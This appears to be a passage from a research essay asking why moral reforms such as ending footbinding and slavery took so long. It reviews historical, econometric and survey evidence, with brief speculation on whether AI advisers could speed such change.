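In China too, the arguments against footbinding were old. Mackie (1996) recounts in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that the Manchu emperors tried and failed to abolish the practice in 1665 and again in 1847. Influential scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth century with no apparent effect. In 1874 missionaries founded the first society against it, for their converts. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Western women founded the Natural Foot Society in Shanghai in 1895, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

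Mackie explains why these pledges succeeded by treating footbinding as a convention, a practice that each family keeps up because it expects the others to. Suppose every family dislikes footbinding but believes that respectable men will marry only women with bound feet. A family that stops alone damages its daughter's marriage prospects, so all of them continue. If a hundred families stop together, their children can marry each other, so stopping does much less damage to their daughters' prospects.

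This obstacle doesn't fit any of the four constraints well. The families may know every argument against the practice and gain nothing from it. They lack assurance that others will stop too, which they can get from a public promise but not from a better argument. If AI-assisted deliberation could show people how many of their neighbours were ready to stop, it might do more against such a practice than an adviser persuading them one at a time.

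Mackie's theory also predicts that such practices will collapse quickly once they begin to decline. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe successive groups of girls, since older women whose feet had been bound could not all have recovered.

But a rival explanation also predicts that footbinding would end quickly. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed almost 1,800 elderly women in rural China and concluded that parents bound girls' feet to keep them sitting at handwork. According to CNN (2017), they found that the practice lasted longest where making cloth at home still paid, and died out once factory cloth and imports had destroyed the value of the work.

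Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, tested this on interviews with 7,683 women in twelve inland provinces. (This is Melissa Brown, not the historian of abolition.) They asked whether a girl had done handwork for sale or wages before marriage, and whether she had heard of a ban on footbinding. They then compared women with and without bound feet, allowing for county, birth year, education and family wealth. Two results stand out:

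- **Handwork.** Girls who did commercial handwork were 1.24 times as likely to have had bound feet as other girls in eleven of the provinces, and 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. When the researchers re-ran the analysis on 10,000 random re-samplings of the data, the link stayed firm in Sichuan but became borderline elsewhere.
- **Bans.** Whether a girl had heard of a ban made no difference to whether she had bound feet, although two-thirds of the women asked had heard of one.

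The result on bans weakens the case that the law ended footbinding. The imperial court banned the practice in 1898, soon withdrew the ban, and reinstated it in 1905. The new republic banned it again in 1912, and later rulers sent soldiers and inspectors to impose fines. Many women unbound their feet to avoid a fine and bound them again afterwards. However, the survey recorded what girls had heard, not what their parents, who made the decision, knew or feared.

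The handwork result is real, but a factor that makes binding 1.05 times as likely can't explain much by itself. Among the 137 women with full records of how much they spun, those with bound feet produced no more cotton a day than the others, which is odd if parents bound feet to get more work done. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips also had no data from the coast, where the practice ended first and where the campaign, the bans and the new cotton mills all arrived in the same decades.

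Researchers also disagree about the role of marriage in footbinding. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips say that bound feet made no significant difference to whether most women married or married up, although women believed otherwise. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (2023) argues from archival data that greater social mobility for men encouraged footbinding, because families competed for the men who rose, and that a higher cost of women's labour discouraged it.

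Japan's campaign against footbinding in Taiwan is the nearest thing to an experiment. Japan took over the island in 1895 and began to discourage the practice through newspaper articles, school visits and local societies. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) uses census records to track footbinding among the Hoklo, the largest ethnic group. In 1905, between 75% and 80% of women over twenty-five had bound feet, but only 54.6% of girls aged 11 to 15 did. The younger girls had reached the usual age for binding after the campaign began, so it probably persuaded some parents.

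The campaign did almost nothing for women whose feet were already bound. Fewer than 1% of them had unbound by 1905, but 63.1% had by 1915. Sugar growing boomed between those years, and a field of sugar cane took about five times as many days of women's work as a field of rice. Townships where cane spread further had more unbinding. To check that cane was the cause, Cheng and colleagues used the narrow-gauge railways that sugar companies built only to carry it, which were unlikely to affect unbinding except by encouraging nearby farmers to plant cane. Where the share of land under cane was one standard deviation higher, about 19 percentage points more women had unbound.

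Taiwan Insight's *The Rise and Fall of Chánzú* (2024) instead attributes the same 63% to Japan's 1915 ban, which it says forced the women to unbind. Cheng and colleagues say the ban covered young girls and let adult women stay as they were. The ban and the census both date from 1915, so timing alone can't show whether the ban caused the unbinding. An island-wide ban could explain part of the overall rise, but not why unbinding was more common where sugar cane was grown.

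The evidence suggests that different things kept different people from giving up footbinding. Persuasion seems to have worked on some parents deciding whether to bind their young daughters' feet. Unbinding was painful for women whose feet were already bound, and most waited until they had something to gain from it. In inland Chinese villages, cheap factory thread probably mattered more than argument or law.

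### Crabs, lobsters and octopuses

One recent British reform did follow quickly on new evidence. Campaigners founded Crustacean Compassion in 2016 to win legal protection for animals such as crabs and lobsters. In 2021 the government introduced a bill to recognise animals as sentient, or capable of feelings such as pain and pleasure. The first version covered only animals with backbones, but the government had also commissioned an independent review of the evidence on invertebrates.

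In *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*, Birch, Browning and colleagues (2021) drew on more than 300 studies of cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs and lobsters. They judged the evidence against eight criteria, including whether an animal weighs a threat of injury against something else it wants. Hermit crabs seem to, because after an electric shock they abandon a less favoured kind of shell more readily than a favoured one.

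LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) announced on 19 November that the government would extend the bill to both groups. The bill became law in April 2022, according to *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*. The test for a binding constraint is unusually easy to apply here, because the bill left these animals out before the review and included them after it. The constraint seems to have been a lack of reliable information.

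The treatment of crabs and lobsters changed much more slowly than the law. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 set up a committee to report on whether government policy takes proper account of animal welfare, but it did not ban boiling lobsters alive. The review that preceded the Act, led by Jonathan Birch, had also raised concerns about removing crabs' claws, selling live animals to untrained handlers and several methods of slaughter, and had recommended electrical stunning wherever possible. The government did not describe live boiling as unacceptable until December 2025, four years after the review, when its animal welfare strategy for England also promised guidance.

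Recognition cost almost nothing, whereas stunning equipment and trained staff would cost fishing firms, shops and restaurants money. Low political priority may explain the delay as well as opposition does. Christopher Brown makes a similar point about Britain in the 1790s, where signing a petition against slavery was easy because hardly any signers owned slaves. In both cases, information changed opinion fastest among people who would not have to pay.

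### Honour and old arguments

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah studied duelling, footbinding and the slave trade, and concluded that new arguments did not end any of them. BN Review's review of his 2010 book, *The Honor Code*, quotes him as saying that the arguments against each practice "were well known and clearly made" long before it ended. He argues that ideas about honour changed instead. Duelling lost its appeal when men of lower rank took it up. Chinese reformers convinced educated people that footbinding disgraced the nation. British workers came to feel that slavery insulted everyone who worked with their hands.

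If Appiah is right, AI that produces more and better arguments would do little to speed reform. But his description of the arguments as "well known" doesn't specify who knew them. Of the women Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips studied, 87% could not read at all, so Chinese scholars' essays had probably never reached them. Clarkson had no new moral argument, but he did have new facts, and the petitions followed.

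Critics have found the idea of honour unclear. The political theorist Sharon Krause (2011), in *"The Honor Code" by Kwame Anthony Appiah*, objects that Appiah's examples are often only about reputation, whereas honour also involves self-respect and living up to a code. The reformer Kang Youwei, for instance, told the emperor that nothing exposed China to ridicule as much as footbinding. James Bowman goes further in the Washington Examiner's *The Right Thing* (2011). He thinks Appiah uses "honour" as another name for public opinion, so saying that honour ended a practice amounts to saying that opinion changed because opinion changed.

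Krause's objection matters less for how long a reform takes, since fear of ridicule can end a practice as well as self-respect can. Bowman's is more serious, but Appiah's account does have a testable implication, which is that reform should follow events that hurt a group's standing, even when nobody has offered a new argument. China's defeat by Japan in 1895 fits, because the largest Chinese society against footbinding formed two years later. The inland villages fit badly, since footbinding continued there for decades after educated opinion had turned against it.

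Shame also depends on what other people can see, so a private talk with an AI moral adviser would make poor use of it. A public consultation would work better, but it could also shame people into dropping a harmless custom.

### Whether abolition was an accident

Christopher Brown thinks the end of slavery was avoidable and even unlikely, though he admits that nobody can prove this. He points out that slavery was still very profitable in the nineteenth century, and he knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to give it up. In its summary of an interview with him, 80,000 Hours adds that slavery existed across much of the world for thousands of years, yet a lasting campaign to abolish it arose only once. If abolition had been bound to happen, we would expect several such campaigns to have arisen independently.

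The rarity of abolitionist movements is weaker evidence than it seems that abolition depended on chance. Industrialisation also began only once, in the same country and period, so we would see a single movement even if industrial society tended to produce abolitionists. Britain's success also made later movements less independent, because Britain pressed other countries to follow.

He thinks an antislavery movement was unlikely to form at all. Once it existed, he thinks, some legal attack on slavery became far more likely, because each generation took up the cause again until a political opportunity arose. On this view, most of the delay came before 1787, while the main arguments were already circulating.

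He says he eats a lot of meat and considers it ethically indefensible. Future people may suppose that meat-eaters today failed to understand what they were doing, he says, but "we know exactly what we're doing". Bentham's Bulldog used the same gap between belief and action to argue that AI advice would fail on the hardest questions. Christopher Brown concludes instead that movements that close the gap are rare and need explaining, and he puts much weight on a few unusual people such as Clarkson. AI could do much of Clarkson's evidence-gathering, but it's unclear whether it could supply his commitment.

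### Resistance by the people harmed

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that argument among the powerful is a poor way to discover moral truth. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she gives the example of the French philosopher Condorcet, who condemned slavery in the eighteenth century but proposed phasing it out over decades. He also supported women's rights, and wanted those granted at once. Anderson sees bias in his willingness to delay freedom for Black slaves but not rights for white women.

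She argues that people with power make the rules and tend to believe that everyone accepts them. Slaveholders, for example, filled volumes with claims that slaves were happier than northern wage workers. In her view, argument can't correct this belief because the powerful can ignore their critics, but contention can. Contention is her word for protest and resistance that stop the powerful from carrying on as usual. Enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while no free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Each escape was evidence that slaves didn't accept the rules, and it also cost the owner money.

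Anderson would expect a perfect AI mediator between slave owners and abolitionists in 1850 to have produced more talk and no result. She says that southern defenders of segregation were happy to talk forever. AI might help more by carrying testimony from the people a practice harms to the people who benefit from it, though the beneficiaries could still switch it off.

Resistance by the victims was important in Haiti, but not every reform requires it. Footbinding ended even though the girls subjected to it were about five years old and never organised. Parliament banned some cruelty to cattle in 1822, and many countries restricted child labour without a revolt by children. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, makes the weaker claim, consistent with these cases, that societies are more likely to correct their biases when everyone affected can take part.

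Animals, infants and people not yet born can't take part. Anderson's weaker claim implies that reforms for them will usually be slower, or will stop at whatever their human allies find convenient. Condorcet, an ally of the enslaved, would have left them in slavery for decades. Modern campaigners for animals may similarly settle for larger cages.

Resistance has partial substitutes. Allies can impose costs themselves, as British families did by refusing to buy sugar grown by slaves. Experiments can stand in for testimony. A hermit crab that gives up its shell to escape a shock shows, much as an escaping slave did, that it does not accept its treatment, although it can't say what it would accept. AI might help to interpret such behaviour or argue on an animal's behalf. But a lobster can't object if an AI misrepresents it, as people can when a human delegate misrepresents them. The AI might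 also be biased, having learned what is reasonable from people who eat lobsters.

### The limits of a few chosen cases

All seven reforms in the table succeeded, and leaving out unfinished campaigns can make the average delay look much shorter than it is. Suppose ten campaigns began in 1870, and four succeeded after fifty years while six are still going. The average for the successes is fifty years, but the other six have already lasted more than 150. Organised societies have campaigned against meat-eating since Britain's Vegetarian Society formed in 1847, but a table of completed reforms leaves out their campaign.

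Which reforms make the list also depends on modern values. The campaign against alcohol had societies, pledges and moral arguments much like those of the other movements. The American Temperance Society formed in 1826, and the United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. Few people now count Prohibition as moral progress. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) suggests judging a change by how it came about, and trusting it more if people reached it by learning or by reducing bias. By that standard, China's bans on footbinding would do badly, even though nearly everyone approves of the result.

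Practices that faded without any organised critique are also missing, though they would be the best evidence that price changes alone can end a practice.

The seven cases are also not independent, so they provide fewer than seven separate tests of what delays reform. The missionaries' pledge against footbinding copied the American pledge against alcohol. New Zealand women won the vote through a branch of an American temperance union, and Brazilian abolitionists could point to the British and American examples.

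## Statistical studies of who backed the abolition of slavery

Historians have disagreed since the 1940s about whether Britain abolished slavery because it was no longer profitable. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that profits from the slave trade had helped to fund Britain's early industry. In his account, the sugar colonies became a smaller part of the economy as industry grew, and planters lost their allies in Britain when manufacturers came to see the colonies' protected market as an obstacle to their own trade. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain ended a profitable slave trade against its own economic interest.

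The dispute is still open. In 2026 the historian James Walvin wrote in History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* that a general consensus had formed around economic reasons, but Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, describes few issues as more contested. If Williams was right, much of the delay in British reform came from waiting for sugar to matter less, and faster persuasion would have saved little time. Persuasion contributed more to abolition if Drescher was right.

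National figures can't settle this. Some support Drescher. The British West Indies produced more than half the world's sugar in 1805, and *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) cites an estimate that ending the trade and slavery cost Britain about 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. But Williams argued that the share of the economy that depended on slavery was shrinking, which could happen while slavery stayed profitable. His claim about early industry has also gained support. *The story of Britain's industrial revolution* (University of Warwick, 2024) reports income gains of more than 40% in the British regions that invested most in slavery, though this does little to explain why slavery ended.

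Industry and the campaign against slavery grew in the same decades, so timing doesn't help show whether interests or values drove support for abolition. Comparing places and people is more useful. If interests drove it, support should have come from those with the least to lose or the most to gain, whereas if values did, people with similar interests should have split according to their beliefs.

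### Petitions from industrial towns

Figueroa and Fouka collected 12,124 petitions against the slave trade or slavery that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833, and matched them to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. Nobody recorded industrial activity by parish in those years, so they built two substitute measures. The first is the share of a parish's land that lies over coal, multiplied by England's coal consumption in each year. The second is the number of water mills the parish had in the fifteenth century (on a logarithmic scale), multiplied by an index of national industrial output. Old mills help predict industrial activity because early factories ran on water power and needed people who could build and repair machinery.

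This design compares each parish with itself over time, so permanent differences between parishes don't affect the results. As industry grew, petitions increased 19.4% more in parishes with the most coal than in parishes with no coal, and 21% more in parishes with ten old mills than in parishes with no old mills. Controlling for terrain, soil and distance from London and the ports reduced the coal effect by about a third and the mill effect by about a fifth.

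Industrial parishes also petitioned more for parliamentary reform and the rights of religious minorities. They did not send more petitions in favour of slavery, so the result does not just reflect crowded places signing more petitions of every kind.

The signatures on a petition can help show who in a town supported abolition, but a fire in 1834 destroyed most of the originals. One from Manchester in 1806 survives, with 2,348 signatures. Local historians found occupations for 281 of the signatories in trade directories. Manufacturers were the largest group, with 43 names, followed by textile workers with 42, although the town had far more textile workers. Manufacturers' names also appear earlier, on page 3 of the roll on average, compared with page 5 for people in other known occupations. Organisers often left petitions in shops and inns for people to sign, so an early signature may indicate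 commitment. But organisers may simply have wanted well-known names at the top, and nobody is certain that the sheets are in their original order.

Figueroa and Fouka also looked at 3,463 men who were adults in 1787 and prominent enough to have an entry in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*. Of these, 162 subscribed to the London committee against the slave trade. Being a Quaker was the best predictor of subscribing, followed by having a manufacturing business or a father with one. No other trait clearly raised the chance.

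### How members of Parliament voted in 1833

Votes in the House of Commons that passed the 1833 Act give a more direct test. Figueroa and Fouka counted a member of Parliament (MP) as anti-slavery if he sided with the abolitionists, who wanted a shorter apprenticeship and less money for slave owners, in at least one recorded vote on the bill. About 37.5% of MPs did. Manufacturers were 36 percentage points more likely to do so than other MPs, or 27 points after allowing for party, religion, education, slave-owning and the character of the constituency.

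The table gives their results for each group. The voting column shows the difference from comparable MPs outside the group, in percentage points.

| Group of MPs | Share with ties to slave-owning | Difference in anti-slavery voting | Moral language in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 4% | +27 | More universalist |
| Merchants | 30% | −2, not significant | No clear difference |
| Gentry | 15% | −1, not significant | No clear difference |
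| Nobility | 7% or 8% | −11, not significant | Less universalist, weak evidence |
| Slave owners | All | −21 | No clear difference |

In the last column, universalist values, as Figueroa and Fouka use the term, emphasize avoiding harm and treating everyone fairly. Communal values emphasize loyalty to one's own group and respect for authority. Figueroa and Fouka measured both by counting words from a standard psychological dictionary in 7,798 parliamentary speeches, and found that manufacturers used more universalist language even in debates unrelated to slavery.

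Figueroa and Fouka argue from the table that financial interest can't fully explain who supported abolition, because nobles had fewer ties to slavery than merchants did, yet seem to have supported abolition less. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The gap for nobles could easily be chance, and the voting figures already adjust for whether each MP owned slaves, so they can't show how slave-owning affected each group's votes. The evidence on language is also weak. All the recorded traits of MPs together explain about 0.2% of the variation in universalist language, and the difference for manufacturers was no longer statistically significant once Figueroa and Fouka compared speeches within the same debate.

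These studies do better at ruling out other explanations. Williams's theory implies that manufacturers opposed slavery because they wanted free trade, but allowing for MPs' views on free trade barely changed the result. It also mattered little whether manufacturers came from constituencies that sent many petitions, or from areas where labour unrest might have made a popular cause convenient.

Only 25 MPs were manufacturers, however. If each was 27 percentage points more likely to vote against slavery, they added about seven anti-slavery MPs in a House of more than 600. If industry helped end slavery, it must have done so mainly outside Parliament, or by changing what other MPs thought they could safely oppose.

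### Why values might need power

Figueroa and Fouka explain the pattern with a model in which groups decide whether to join a campaign. A group joins when

*v* ≥ *s* + *m* / *d*

Here *v* is how much the group values ending slavery, *s* is its income from slavery and *m* is the cost of campaigning. *d*, which depends on the group's power, is how much its joining raises the chance of success.

Suppose *v* is 10, *s* is 2 and *m* is 1, and a weak group would raise the chance of success, *d*, by only 0.05. Then *s* + *m*/*d* is 22, which is more than *v*, so the group stays out. If the group grows rich and *d* rises to 0.2, the sum falls to 7 and the group joins, although its values and its stake in slavery haven't changed. A more committed group, with *v* at 25, would have joined at the start. In the model, the Quakers are the committed group and the manufacturers are the newly rich one. The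 burden of campaigning also falls as more people take part, so each group that joins makes it easier for the next to join.

Both Williams and Drescher are partly right in this model. Industry made income from slavery less important, as Williams said, but the groups that led the campaign for abolition were those whose values already inclined them towards it. Figueroa and Fouka also see support for a third historian, David Brion Davis, who thought industrialists opposed slavery because it was the opposite of the free labour on which their own rise depended.

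The claim that the values came first is the hardest to establish. Factory owners might have become universalist because of how they made their living, in which case industry changed what people believed as well as who held power. Figueroa and Fouka say they can't explain why manufacturers held these values. They point out that Quakers expelled members who traded in slaves, and that slave-owning MPs used no less universalist language than other MPs, so beliefs did not always follow income.

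### What an instrument does

Parishes with medieval mills may have differed from others in ways that affected petitioning independently of industry. They might have been richer, for example, or had stronger landlords. Economists often handle this problem with an instrumental variable, which shifts the suspected cause but affects the outcome only through that cause.

Figueroa and Fouka used the landscape to estimate the effect of mills on petitions. A water wheel needs both plenty of water and a drop in height, so they multiplied each parish's water flow by its slope, while controlling for flow and slope separately. The product predicts where people built mills. As national industry grew, each extra unit of this product was associated with increases of 0.00148 on the petition scale and 0.00687 on the mill scale. Dividing the first number by the second gives an estimated effect of 0.215.

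The estimate relies on two main assumptions. The first is that the instrument predicts the cause, which can be checked and is true here. The second is that the instrument affects the outcome only through that cause, which no test can prove. Dividing by 0.00687 multiplies any error from the second assumption by about 146. Suppose steep, wet parishes also had more dissenting chapels, and the chapels alone added 0.0005 to the petition scale. The estimate would then be about 0.07 too high, which is a third of its value.

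The estimate of 0.215 is also about twenty times the 0.0105 that Figueroa and Fouka get without the instrument. They suggest two reasons for the gap, that records of old mills are patchy and that mills mattered most in places where the terrain was the only reason to build one. Both are plausible, but the gap could also arise if the landscape affected petitions in some way other than through mills. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

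### Slave revolts and compensation

Leon-Ablan's unfinished draft credits part of the change to enslaved people themselves. He argues that revolts destroyed buildings and crops, raised the cost of troops and made slaves a riskier investment, so owners living in Britain became more willing to give up their slaves for compensation and pressed their local MPs to agree.

The compensation records show who owned slaves, where the owners lived and which colony their slaves were in. Leon-Ablan used them to count how many owners in each of 192 borough constituencies in England and Wales had slaves in colonies that had a revolt of at least 1,000 people between 1823 and 1832. He then checked whether the constituency had an MP who voted with the abolitionists in at least one of seven divisions in June and July 1833. Constituencies with more affected owners were more likely to have such an MP. He calculates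 that revolts account for 37 to 43 of the 89 votes for abolition from these constituencies, but the standard error of his main estimate implies a much wider range, from about 5 to about 80.

Leon-Ablan used the ruggedness of each colony as an instrument, on the theory that mountains make it easier to organise a revolt and escape. This barely changed the result, but it is weak confirmation. Jamaica was rugged, had large revolts and held by far the most slaves, so the instrument may do little more than pick out the constituencies with many Jamaican owners. His comparison within Jamaica is more convincing. He counted only owners in the four north-western parishes where the 1831–32 revolt took place, and still found an effect.

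He also looked at colonies without large revolts, where owners should have had no effect on votes. The estimates for Barbados, Antigua and St Vincent are not statistically significant, which he takes as support. But the St Vincent estimate is larger than the Jamaica estimate and is insignificant only because it is less precise, so it doesn't rule out a similar effect there.

Leon-Ablan thinks owners wanted abolition on terms that suited them. The bigger difficulty is explaining why they would then press their MPs to vote with the abolitionist side, which wanted to pay them less. They may have wanted to show general support for the bill, or the number of affected owners may reflect something else about these towns.

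Some of his evidence fits this explanation. Slave prices in Jamaica fell after a revolt in 1823–24, although the price series ends before the much larger revolt of 1831–32. The Marquis of Chandos, chairman of the West India lobby, declared himself an abolitionist in early 1833 and later claimed compensation for 379 slaves. Candidates who pledged to support abolition were no more likely to stand or win in places where many slave owners had suffered from revolts, so those places don't seem to have been more abolitionist to begin with.

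The records limit both British studies. The bill passed its second reading without a vote, and the abolitionists lost all seven of the divisions that Leon-Ablan counts. The votes show which MPs wanted tougher terms for owners, but not which would have kept slavery if the £20 million had not been on offer.

### Paying to stop other countries' slave ships

The naval patrols against the slave trade are a useful comparison because Britain kept paying for them long after it freed its own slaves. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a paper by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, *The long campaign*, which uses new archival data on the patrols and on attempts in Parliament to end them. At their peak, in the late 1840s and early 1850s, the patrols took up more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. Over the whole campaign they captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000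 people, but they reduced the trade only modestly, and the large fall came after Brazil passed its own law against the trade in 1850.

Critics wanted to save the money spent on the patrols, and Parliament defeated one motion to end them in 1850. Gwee and Tan studied MPs' votes on such proposals and found that ideology was the main explanation for support. The blog Marginal Revolution, which usually favors interest-based explanations of politics, accepts this finding and adds that Britain gained no direct economic benefit from the patrols.

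This is the best evidence that values could sustain a costly policy. But West Indian planters who had lost their own slaves had a motive to stop rival growers in Brazil from buying more, so self-interest may explain some of the support. The evidence also concerns a policy already in place, run by a state whose governing class had by then accepted abolition, so values may have been enough to keep the patrols going but not enough to end slavery in 1792.

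### Landowners against landowners in Brazil

Brazil ended slavery without anything like Britain's industrial revolution. Seyler and Silve (2021), in *Frontier planters, immigrants, and the abolition of slavery in Brazil*, matched votes on the emancipation bills of 1884 to 1888 with the character of 122 electoral districts. They express the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much districts typically differed:

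- Where the enslaved share of the population was one standard deviation higher (9 percentage points), a legislator was 27 points more likely to vote against emancipation.
- Where the immigrant share was one standard deviation higher (4 points), a legislator was 15 points more likely to vote for it.
- In districts with many slaves, 20 square kilometres more land in *quilombos*, the settlements of people who had escaped, made a vote for emancipation 8 points more likely.

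Planters who could hire immigrants needed slaves less, and planters whose slaves could easily escape found slavery more expensive. Both groups could therefore back abolition without being persuaded that slavery was wrong.

Seyler and Silve need instruments because, for example, immigrants may have chosen places where slavery was already collapsing, and the immigration figures come from the 1890 census, two years after abolition. So they use the religious communities already present in 1872 to predict where immigrants would have settled. This assumes that whatever drew the earlier settlers had no separate influence on votes in the 1880s. For slavery, they use old trade routes and the places where colonists had enslaved Indigenous people, which assumes that the routes had no lasting effect on politics except through slavery. They found that the routes didn't predict later economic activity,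 which supports this assumption but can't rule out every other channel.

The Brazilian result fits Williams's theory better than Drescher's, though not exactly. Slavery was still profitable for many planters in 1888. It ended because other planters could do without it and landowners were no longer united.

### Persuasion without power

Direct financial interest in slavery consistently predicts opposition to abolition. The evidence that values had a separate effect is less direct, but the patrols, the Quakers and the manufacturers' votes all suggest they did. In Britain, at least, those values seem to have prevailed only after people who held them gained wealth, votes and standing. Parliament had dismissed a Quaker petition in 1783.

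In Figueroa and Fouka's model, a technology that spreads arguments without shifting power would probably produce more petitions and little new law, which is roughly what happened between 1788 and 1792. Better arguments raise *v*, but in the example above the weak group would have to care more than twice as much, 22 instead of 10, before it joined. Making it easier to organise would help more, since cutting *m* from 1 to 0.4 would lower the threshold to 10, which is just enough for the group to join. The campaign could still fail, because its chance of success depends on the combined power of everyone who joins. AI could also shift power, in either direction.

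Persuasion would do more if it reached powerful people who had little to lose. There were many of them in 1833. Of the 550 MPs in Figueroa and Fouka's data, 499 had no recorded tie to slave-owning, yet well under half of all MPs voted even once for the abolitionist side. Some of the rest were absent. But direct income from slavery can't have held back most of the 499, and persuading a quarter of them would have counted for more than the votes of all 25 manufacturers.

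It is unclear how far these findings apply to other practices. The two British studies use votes on the same 1833 bill, and British pressure helped start Brazil's retreat from slavery, so the cases are not independent. Slavery also had features that many practices lack. Enslaved people could revolt or escape, which made slavery more expensive to maintain. Few British voters owned slaves, and the government could buy out those who did. Footbinding, for example, had no owners to compensate.

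Meat is probably the hardest comparison. A rising industry with no stake in animal farming could play the part manufacturers played in abolition, and makers of meat substitutes might become such an industry. But almost every voter buys meat, so *s* is small but above zero for nearly everyone.

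## Surveys on whether people change their minds or generations replace each other

Votes and petitions show which groups backed a reform, but rarely whether individuals changed sides. Surveys come closer to showing this. Interviewers for the General Social Survey have asked American adults many of the same questions since 1972, and researchers elsewhere run similar surveys. The results bear on the generational constraint. If adults keep the views they formed when young, better arguments will mostly influence people who have not yet made up their minds, and a reform that needs a majority will have to wait for them to grow up.

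### Splitting a change in opinion into two parts

Public opinion in a country can change in two ways. In cohort replacement, older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. In intracohort change, people in the same birth cohort change their views over time.

Generational replacement changes public opinion slowly. If 1.5% of adults die each year and are replaced by the same number of young people, who are 50 percentage points more favourable to a reform, support rises by 0.75 points a year. A 20-point shift then takes about 27 years. Better teaching might widen the gap between the generations, but the gap can't exceed 100 points, so replacement alone would need at least 13 years to produce the same shift.

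To measure the two parts in real surveys, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, used a method that Glen Firebaugh published in 1989. It fits a straight line to everyone's answers:

support = constant + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Intracohort change, the part due to people changing their minds, is *p* multiplied by the number of years between the first and last surveys. Replacement is *c* multiplied by the rise in the average birth year of the adults surveyed. If *p* is 1.2 points per year, *c* is 0.5 points per birth year, and the average birth year rises by ten years over a decade, then changed minds account for 12 points and replacement for 5.

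The method can't fully separate the effects of age, period (the events of the time) and cohort, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year. Two different explanations fit the numbers above and predict identical survey answers. In the first, ageing has no effect, period effects raise everyone's support by 1.2 points a year, and each birth year is 0.5 points more favourable than the last. In the second, people lose 0.3 points with every year of age, period effects add 1.5 points a year, and each birth year is only 0.2 points more favourable than the last. If the period effects stopped, support would keep rising by 0.5 points a year under the first explanation but by only 0.2 under the second. A forecast that assumes young people will keep their current views is therefore a guess about which explanation is true.

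### How often adults change their minds

A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals change. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) analysed 183 questions that the General Social Survey asked the same people three times over four years, in panels run between 2006 and 2014. They tested whether adults have fixed views and give answers that vary around them, which they called "settled dispositions", or whether new experiences cause lasting changes in those views, which they called "active updating".

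The two accounts differ in what best predicts a person's third answer. If people update, the second answer should be a better guide than the first, because it is more recent. If they only waver, both should be equally good. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

where φ is 0.5 if people only waver and moves toward 1 as lasting change becomes more common. The other number, β, measures how consistent people are overall.

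One question was whether a woman pregnant by rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 were wavering, about half, or 129, would have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, under 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That is probably too few. If 37 people had really changed their minds and the other 220 were wavering, the 37 plus half of the 220 would have repeated their new answer, which also makes 147. But even 37 people is under 2% of the sample.

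Kiley and Vaisey found no lasting change on 75 of 183 survey questions. On most of the others, they estimated that under 1% of people made a lasting change over two years, and the estimate was not above 5% on any question. Lasting change was more common for things that other people help to keep in place, such as going to church or belonging to a political party. On a few subjects, including general political outlook and whether most people can be trusted, they found no lasting change after age 30.

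The method ignores any shift that moves everyone the same way, so it would miss a whole population warming to a cause together, which matters for reform. Vaisey and Kiley's follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), partly addresses this with a different technique that lets the average move. They ran it on each panel separately, which produced 536 data sets from the same 183 questions. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the data sets and active updating in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Active updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, owning a gun and going to a bar. A version that allowed no change in anyone's view or in the average still fitted 83% of the data sets acceptably.

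Four years is short compared with most reform lags, however. If 1% of people change their minds every two years, all in the same direction, opinion moves ten points in twenty years. Studies of longer panels do find more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six panels from five countries, some of which followed people for decades. According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Lersch found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions, but the average person moved only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, that is roughly 3.5 percentage points, and the net shift is smaller because people move in both directions. Replacement in the example above would produce 7.5 points a decade.

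Edelmann and colleagues think the two camps mostly agree on the facts and should be asking how much people change rather than whether they do, since nearly everyone changes a little on most things. They analyzed 609 questions from seven panels. After they excluded random wavering, changes during the panel typically explained 9.4% of the variation in answers, and differences that existed when the panel began explained the rest. The highest share explained by change on any question was 26%. These figures somewhat understate adult change, because a 60-year-old who changed sides at 45, before the panel began, counts as having always been on the new side.

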